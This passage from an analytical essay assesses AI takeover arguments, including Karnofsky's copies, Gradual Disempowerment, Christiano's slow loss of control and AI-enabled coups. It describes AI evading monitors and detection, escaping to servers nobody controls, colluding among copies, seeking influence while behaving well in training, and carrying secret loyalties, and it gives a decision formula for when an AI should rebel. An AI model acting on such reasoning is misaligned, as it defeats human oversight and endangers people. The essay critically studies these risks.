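His argument is strong against unlimited growth, but an AI might need much less growth to get a dangerous lead. Even with constant recalcitrance, Bostrom's model gives a tenfold increase in under four years. The point at which such growth could start also looks closer than it did in 2022. In a statement reprinted by Clark, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would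 speed up progress. Participants in a workshop that Clark also describes concluded that automating AI research could give whoever did it a rapidly compounding advantage. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of recalcitrance, and they come from people who are partly describing their own companies.

Fast growth gives one AI a decisive lead only if its rivals don't grow just as fast. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that by the time some AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will already have transformed human research or killed people by more ordinary means. He still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano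 took over the case for gradual takeoff from Robin Hanson, who made similar arguments in 2008.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* that a small difference can matter enormously at a threshold. A million neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction become about 40 after 500 generations if each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones, and about 20 billion if each leads to 1.02. They suspect a similar threshold lies between today's AI and AI that can develop its own technologies. They also point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT had almost no equals when they came out.

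The chain reaction shows that such thresholds can exist, but it doesn't show that AI will reach one. ChatGPT is weak evidence that it will, because competitors caught up and OpenAI's early lead never gave it control over them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be no threshold, but argue that several AIs could cooperate against people just as well. Humanity could then lose even if no single system had a decisive lead.

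Kraus thinks billions of highly competent AI agents could exist before the first superintelligence and help to restrain it. But these agents may not be fully independent of one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Those ten minds could still restrain one another, but a flaw in one of them might affect a million agents at once.

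### Turning a lead into power

A very intelligent AI would still start with less money and fewer allies than a government. Grace knows of no good reason to expect a more intelligent agent to overtake a less intelligent one that has more control over the world. Elephants, for example, are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Among people, higher intelligence is useful but doesn't bring anything close to world domination. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

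Defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence would be further above us than any person is above another. Grace anticipates this and points out that the range of human ability is already wide in some fields. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Her evidence shows that intelligence doesn't automatically win, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that can copy itself, since neither elephants nor people with high IQs can do that.

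She also argues that people owe their power mostly to knowledge that societies have built up and shared. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water. Someone slightly more intelligent than any human therefore shouldn't expect to invent better weapons than 100,000 people working together. The Manhattan Project needed that many people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with help from the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

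Sable's speed partly answers this. If the project took 300,000 years of human work, Sable could do as much thinking in about 21 runs of 16 hours. But most of the project's workers built and ran enormous factories, and no amount of thinking could have replaced that work. An AI with a similar project would need a way to get the physical work done before anyone responded.

Other people's technology would also be improving in the meantime. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in his 2025 response to *AI 2027* that the leading AI's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly change. In one ending, an AI infects most of humanity with quietly spreading biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin argued that a world with such advanced biology should also have better air filters, quicker detection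 of germs and better treatments. He also expects people to use AI to defend against hacking and manipulation, especially if they have their own systems that the leading AI doesn't control.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that defences would help much. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that an AI shut out of commercial DNA laboratories could pay a less careful laboratory abroad, buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or start a religion. They also think that any AI clever enough to repair the whole internet would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

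Some defensive work doesn't require a superintelligence. Claude has already helped to prove that parts of widely used software can't crash. A defence can also be worthwhile without blocking every route. An AI that has to found a religion instead of ordering DNA needs more time and more people, which gives others more chances to notice. Buterin's argument is weakest where defences exist but nobody has installed them, or where people have let the leading AI design them.

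### Staying undetected

The longer an AI's preparations take, the harder they are to keep secret. An AI with a 2 per cent chance of exposure each week will stay hidden for four weeks about 92 per cent of the time, but for three years only about 4 per cent of the time. An AI that can't develop new technology quickly therefore has to be much better at hiding than one that can.

Kraus finds the secrecy in the Sable story implausible. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and governments have no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's advanced cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and the plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus suggests several ways to make hiding harder, such as investigating when an AI starts thinking in a language nobody understands, protecting its weights better, and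 having cheap AI models constantly check its memory and messages.

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to give Sable a challenge. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that the company uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and that the most reckless real companies would be less careful. This is a fair answer about Galvanic's precautions, but it doesn't explain why everyone outside the company is so incurious. By late 2026, AISI was publishing tests of what the strongest models could break into, and Britain's NCSC was already warning about attacks that used AI. Investigators today would probably consider that an AI was involved, though they might still assume that a criminal was giving it instructions and waste time looking for one.

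### Getting it right first time

Many accounts assume that a misaligned AI would wait until it was almost certain to win, since it might get only one chance. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist, argues that competition could push AI systems to rebel too early. If an AI waits, its developers may retrain it, or a rival with different goals may overtake it.

Suppose it has a probability p₁ of winning now and p₂ of winning later, and a probability q of losing its chance by waiting. If all it cares about is winning, it should act now when

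p₁ > (1 − q)p₂

If a system has a 20 per cent chance of taking over now and a 90 per cent chance later, but an 80 per cent risk of losing that later chance by waiting, then waiting gives it only an 18 per cent chance of success. It does slightly better by acting immediately, though it would fail four times out of five. A visible failure would warn people, who could study what went wrong and watch later systems more closely.

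The essay also questions whether any AI could calculate its whole plan in advance. No amount of intelligence lets you reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their conversations, because the record may not contain the information needed. An AI can often look for more information or choose a plan with room for mistakes, but both may take time and increase the risk of discovery.

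People might also miss the warning or do too little about it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity responds badly to shocks, but Kraus thinks a claim that broad would need its own book. Nobody can therefore estimate with much confidence how much failed attempts would improve our chances. Still, a future with several visible failures would be quite different from one in which the first attempt by any AI kills everyone.

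### Doing without people

After a takeover, the AI would also have to keep itself running. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would recognise that it depended on people for electricity, chips and construction, and so would want to preserve humanity. In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before building one. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, gave a shorter version in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, though mainly about misuse.

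Swoboda and colleagues reply that these critics underestimate a superintelligence. It could make money in financial markets, influence public opinion with fake people, and hack into weapons it had not been given control of. It could also hide copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

This is a good answer to Schmidt, since an AI that expected people to switch it off would prepare for that. It handles the question of labour poorly, because an AI that made money on the stock market could pay people to work but would still need them, and its hidden copies would still need electricity. Swoboda and colleagues also derive these feats largely from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which can't settle whether an AI could overcome all the checkpoints. Even an AI that hacks far better than any person isn't guaranteed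 entry to every military network.

These arguments are more persuasive about the period before anyone builds a superintelligence. Developers may not recognise that their next model is dangerous, and competition discourages them from stopping. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, none of the leading companies paused.

Kokotajlo expects that whoever controls all the AIs won't need humans. That may be true once AI and robots can do all the necessary work. But by then, people will have spent years building the robots and factories, so an AI that wanted to get rid of us suddenly might have to wait until that work was done. An AI could take control earlier if people kept working for it, knowingly or not.

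### Multiplying the probabilities

If each of the five premises has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

A plan can therefore be unlikely even if every step looks likely. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any particular story is improbable, and reply that many paths could lead to the same end. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, but they had no room for them. With three independent routes, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is

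1 − (1 − 0.33)^3 ≈ 70%

Neither calculation is reliable, because the steps and the routes affect one another. An AI that got far ahead would probably also be better at hiding and planning. If getting ahead raised its chance at each of the other four steps to 95 per cent, the overall chance for one route would be about 65 per cent instead of 33. The steps can also work against each other, as when the AI has to hurry and takes more risks. The result also depends on how many steps somebody divides the story into. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, but if five of them follow almost automatically from the others, that figure is much too low.

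The three routes, meanwhile, probably share steps. If they all depend on the same lead, secrecy and ability to manage without people, and differ only in the other two steps, the chance that at least one works is

0.8^3 × (1 − (1 − 0.8^2)^3) ≈ 49%

If the first failure alerts everyone and ends the AI's chances, the other routes add nothing and the total is 33 per cent again. So a hundred stories that all assume the same unopposed AI are not much better evidence than one. These figures only illustrate the reasoning, since nobody has measured any of the five probabilities. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put one journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 per cent. This argument alone would justify that figure only if each of the five steps had an independent probability of about 99.9 per cent.

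The probabilities depend mostly on how far the AI is ahead of its opponents. If it were only slightly better than the best human at each of Bostrom's six tasks, it would be superhuman but would probably lose, because it would face governments, companies and thousands of experts, many of them using AI only a few months behind it. If it had a large enough lead over all of them together, it might win even if it were far from omnipotent and couldn't break good encryption, predict next month's weather or persuade a determined guard.

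## Catastrophe without extraordinary capability

Several writers have argued that AI not much more capable than a skilled person could cause a catastrophe. Instead of extraordinary capability, they assume, for example, that companies will run enormous numbers of AI systems with the same aims, or that people will hand over authority and be unable to take it back. An AI needs less of a capability advantage over everyone else to cause a catastrophe if people have already put it in charge of important things.

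Critics reply that people would notice and change course. This objection is stronger against these scenarios than against a sudden takeover, because most of them involve more people and take years.

### A population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone even if no single system were smarter than a person. He imagines AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and he thinks the danger would come from the large number of copies.

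Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training takes C operations and one copy needs r operations a second, the same amount of computing could run this many copies for a year:

C / (r × 3.15 × 10^7)

Karnofsky uses 10^30 for C and 10^14 for r, both adapted from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing human-level AI might need. With 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, the formula gives about 3.2 × 10^8 copies, which he rounds to 300 million. That would be about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. He thinks there might soon be billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run on less computing.

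Developers don't publish these figures for their 2026 models, so updating the calculation takes some guesswork. Suppose training takes 10^27 operations and the model uses 100 billion weights to write each token. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 operations a second. The formula then gives about 3.2 million copies, 100 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 14 million full-time employees. Any of these guesses could be badly wrong, but if they are right, the copies would outnumber the staff of any private company and fall far short of the human population. Today's models still can't do everything a remote worker can.

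In *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón disputes the method because a computer also needs enough memory to hold the model. His example is GPT-3, which he assumes OpenAI trained on 1,024 chips. Those chips can do enough operations per second to run roughly 100,000 copies, each writing a token a second. But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and each chip holds at most 32, so the chips together have room for only about 90 copies. This probably understates how much the chips could do, because a single copy in memory can hold many conversations at once. Companies serve millions of customers this way, though each conversation takes up some memory of its own.

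### Acting together

A large population doesn't automatically have power. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants, some 70,000 British soldiers, and a much larger number of Indians who worked for them. Most of the population had no way to act together against British rule.

Karnofsky largely assumes that the copies would act together. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later essays. In a footnote he mentions that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but that doesn't explain why they would agree.

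Copies of one model might agree more easily than people do, because they have the same weights. Suppose a company uses ten AI monitors to watch its other systems, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of siding with a rebellion. The chance that all ten do so is one in 10 billion. If the monitors are copies that always make the same choice, that chance rises to 10 per cent. But identical weights don't guarantee shared aims. If each copy acts to get high marks for its own work, the copies compete, and one of them might gain by reporting another.

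Some people expect a balance of power to protect us, since many companies and governments will have AI. Karnofsky, like Yudkowsky and Soares, answers that the AIs could cooperate against us, so what matters is their total number and resources compared with ours. He is right if the systems share an aim. An American model and a Chinese one with different strange goals could still make a deal against us, but each would have to trust the other to keep it.

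Another objection is that people own the computers and could switch them off. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies that the AIs would look for a "headquarters" where nobody could shut them down. They might persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to work hard for it. From there they could make money, build robots and recruit more people, until attacking the site became as unattractive as attacking a small, well-armed country. Keeping AI scarce might not help either, because an escaped AI would have plenty of unused computers to copy itself onto.

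The AIs would still have to manage without human labour, as they would after a sudden takeover. Karnofsky expects people to have solved much of this problem for them by then, because putting AIs in charge of factories, vehicles and weapons would be profitable. His argument therefore depends at least as much on what people do with AI as on the 300 million copies.

He also expects warning signs, such as AI systems that get caught stealing or lying, but doubts that people would stop using AI because of them. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because many uprisings fail when somebody informs on the plotters. A company can read its AIs' messages and retrain the ones it distrusts, which no government can do with rebels. This advantage lasts only as long as people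 can understand the messages.

### Ordinary skills at a hundred times the speed

Ricón doesn't think the number of copies matters much, because one well-placed system would be dangerous enough. He wrote his essay after noticing that many people dismiss AI risk because the usual scenarios sound like science fiction. So his scenario excludes advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement, and any skill at manipulation beyond that of the best human con artist. He also assumes that science has no revolutionary weapons left to discover. His AI's only advantages are speed, an excellent memory and superior planning. To isolate the question of capability, he gives it a hostile goal and no safeguards.

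He asks readers to imagine that everyone at Google could share thoughts, remember anything they liked, and think 100 times as fast as normal. He believes such an organisation could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

In one of his short scenarios, an AI uses a stolen identity to register a company and open a bank account online, then hires a chief of staff to handle anything that requires a person. It poses as the founder, a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It fills the company's internal chat with invented colleagues so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots can run the factory without people, the AI opens more factories in other countries under different names. In another scenario, the AI pays strangers in cryptocurrency to carry out small tasks.

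Parts of this scenario have precedents. Investors once valued OlympusDAO, a cryptocurrency project, at more than a billion dollars, although its founder was known only as "Zeus". But raising money anonymously is easier than running a robot factory that suppliers, banks, tax inspectors and neighbours have some reason to look at. Ricón himself thinks that somebody would eventually notice, perhaps because the employees told their friends about their exciting jobs. He also isn't sure that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and experts on site.

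His AI is also less ordinary than it sounds. At 100 times human speed, it could do a year's planning in under four days. This speed would help a lot with hacking or paperwork, but it wouldn't make a supplier deliver motors any sooner. Nintil's scenarios show that an AI wouldn't need magical powers to begin acquiring resources. They are less convincing about the later stages, where the AI has to turn those resources into something governments can't take away.

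### How people could lose influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the future even if every AI did what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The systems also depend on human work, which gives them an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work instead, the dependence disappears, and people also become less able to steer the systems deliberately. For example, a strike has little force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

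In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses therefore depend on customers who earn wages. If AI became cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take.

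The loss of influence might look like prosperity at first. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while people's share of it fell to a fifth of what it is now. They would be twice as rich but have only a fifth of their former influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Wages may give poor warning of this. In a simple model the paper adapts from two economists' work, wages rise while people do the tasks that AI can't, then collapse before automation is complete.

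Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to share power. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It could also use AI for policing and surveillance, which would make protest less effective.

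Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of money. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so it doesn't show what happens when a state can manage without them.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, pass on and respond to most of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of other companies' models, some of which could then easily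 imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this did little harm, so it is weak evidence that culture could come to harm people.

These changes could reinforce each other. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would make up for lost wages, but people would then rely on the state for their living just as it stopped needing them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions on AI.

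*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification of AI risks, describes the competence that gradual loss of control requires as "variable". That slightly understates the requirement in Kulveit and colleagues' version of the argument, which depends on AI that can compete with people in almost every role, though it doesn't have to be brilliant at any of them. AI that replaced half of all workers would cause upheaval, but governments and businesses would still need the other half.

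### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks people would resist much more than these scenarios assume. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the scenarios treat society as passive and include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. History suggests that people who lose their livelihoods to machines organise against them, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The workers whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise, since many will be highly skilled professionals. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

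He adds that people may react before AI becomes very capable. Strikes, new laws or a revolution could change how AI develops if enough people expect it to transform the world. He calls this a "social singularity". He also doubts that disempowerment would happen in the same way everywhere, because countries would respond differently. The European Union might protect workers, for example, and the Chinese government might keep a tight hold on AI.

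Jedlička makes a good case that the process wouldn't be smooth, but a weaker one that people would win. The Luddites lost, and he acknowledges that their direct effect was short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen whoever suppresses it, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently. He also expects many people to side with AI because they work for the industry or have grown attached to a chatbot.

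Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country which held AI back would fall behind those that didn't. How much this matters depends on the difference in growth rates. If a cautious country's economy grew 3 per cent a year and a rival economy of the same initial size grew 4 per cent, the rival's would be about a fifth larger after 20 years, which is tolerable. If the rival's grew 10 per cent a year, it would be nearly four times as large. The argument is strong only if handing authority to AI brings very large gains, and a country might get most of those gains while keeping people in charge of its army, courts and elections.

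People would have many years to respond, but that is reassuring only if they keep the power to do so. If they had a 10 per cent chance each year of making a lasting correction, their chance of succeeding within 20 years would be about 88 per cent. But if the yearly chance started at 10 per cent and halved every three years, as strikes and votes became less effective, the chance that they would ever succeed would be only about 39 per cent, however long they had. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, while employers still need the people who might strike and governments still need the soldiers who might refuse to fire on them.

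### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow loss of control that begins with an ordinary problem. Improving something we can measure is easier than getting what we actually want. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. AI systems that learn by trial and error would become very good at improving whatever was measured, and people would find it increasingly hard to tell how they had done it. Investors who tried to use their profits to do good might end up surrounded by advisers who only made them feel that they had succeeded.

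Some AI systems might also come to seek influence. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well in training, so training could select it by accident. Such systems would be useful and well behaved until society depended on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. They might then stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Humans could also lose control without an obvious disaster. For example, a general could give an order and find that the army's machines ignored it.

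Some readers thought the essay was about AI that persuades people. Christiano explained in the comments that by "influence" he also meant control of the military. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely danger is a world in which very few people understand the most important fields.

He expects people to notice that something is wrong but to disagree about what it is, since many of them would be getting richer and the AI's effects would resemble ordinary lobbying or corruption. He also makes a good point against relying on early warnings. If people are skilled at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive changes, and the next failure might be too large to recover from.

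Christiano's readers raised two objections. One thought that AI could improve human reasoning as well as outpace it, so people might keep up. This seems likely for a while, but people would need some way to tell good advice from advice that only sounded good. Another suggested that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police each other. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that this isn't likely unless they can coordinate. Someone replied that China's military commanders became warlords in the early 20th century without any elaborate agreement, because each saw an opportunity as central authority collapsed. Christiano thought that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

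The scenario also requires more capability than its everyday examples suggest. By the end, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that AI has refined by trial and error. One commenter on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) argues that an AI trying to reduce crime might start with education and cleaner air, but would end up rewiring people's brains with nanotechnology if it pursued the goal hard enough. The argument would then depend on the extraordinary technology it was meant to avoid. Christiano's slow decline doesn't require such technology, since ordinary deception would be enough if nobody could check the results.

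### Coups that need fewer people

AI could also help someone seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a very small group take over a country, perhaps even an established democracy. People who attempt coups have always needed many people to help them, and those people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted against it within hours.

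AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check without outwitting anyone. A head of government could replace staff and troops with AI systems that obeyed him personally, whatever the law said. Insiders at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it could pass that loyalty on to the models it helped to build, including some military ones. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a few people might keep a much stronger AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons, though this route, unlike the others, depends on a large lead in capability.

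Replacing helpers with machines also makes a plot easier to hide. If a general has to recruit 20 commanders, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing on him, the plot has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret (0.95^20). If AI systems command most of the units and he needs only two people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

People would almost certainly notice an attempt to replace the whole army all at once with machines that answered to one man. While armies still consist mostly of people, a legislature can require military AI to refuse illegal orders and to come from several suppliers, precautions of the kind that Davidson and his co-authors recommend. But the army might automate one unit at a time, with a sensible military justification for each, and people might not ask whom the machines obeyed until there was a crisis. A secret loyalty would be even harder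 to notice, because the model could behave normally until its makers gave it a signal. Outside experts would have to look for it before the army installed the model.

A leader who removed everyone who might disobey would have nobody left to check the AI. If the AI was misaligned, it might keep the power it had seized for him.

### What people could still change

People decide how many AI systems to run, what authority to give them and who can switch them off, but nobody can lower the ceiling on intelligence. Arguments that assume less capability therefore leave people more ways to prevent catastrophe and more warning signs to watch for. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

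They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of property, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect these measures only to buy time, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts one alone may lose out to others. They know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

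Ricón thinks society should become harder to take over, with better computer security, stronger defences against disease, and cooperation among the owners of large data centres. Ivan Vendrov, who read a draft of his essay, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the motorway, and thought it would be much cheaper to make the AI safe. Vendrov is probably right about the cost if every developer is careful. But someone planning a coup would need AI that is safe in the sense that it does what its owner wants. As Ricón points out, if a misaligned AI could easily take over the world, an obedient one could do it for its owner.
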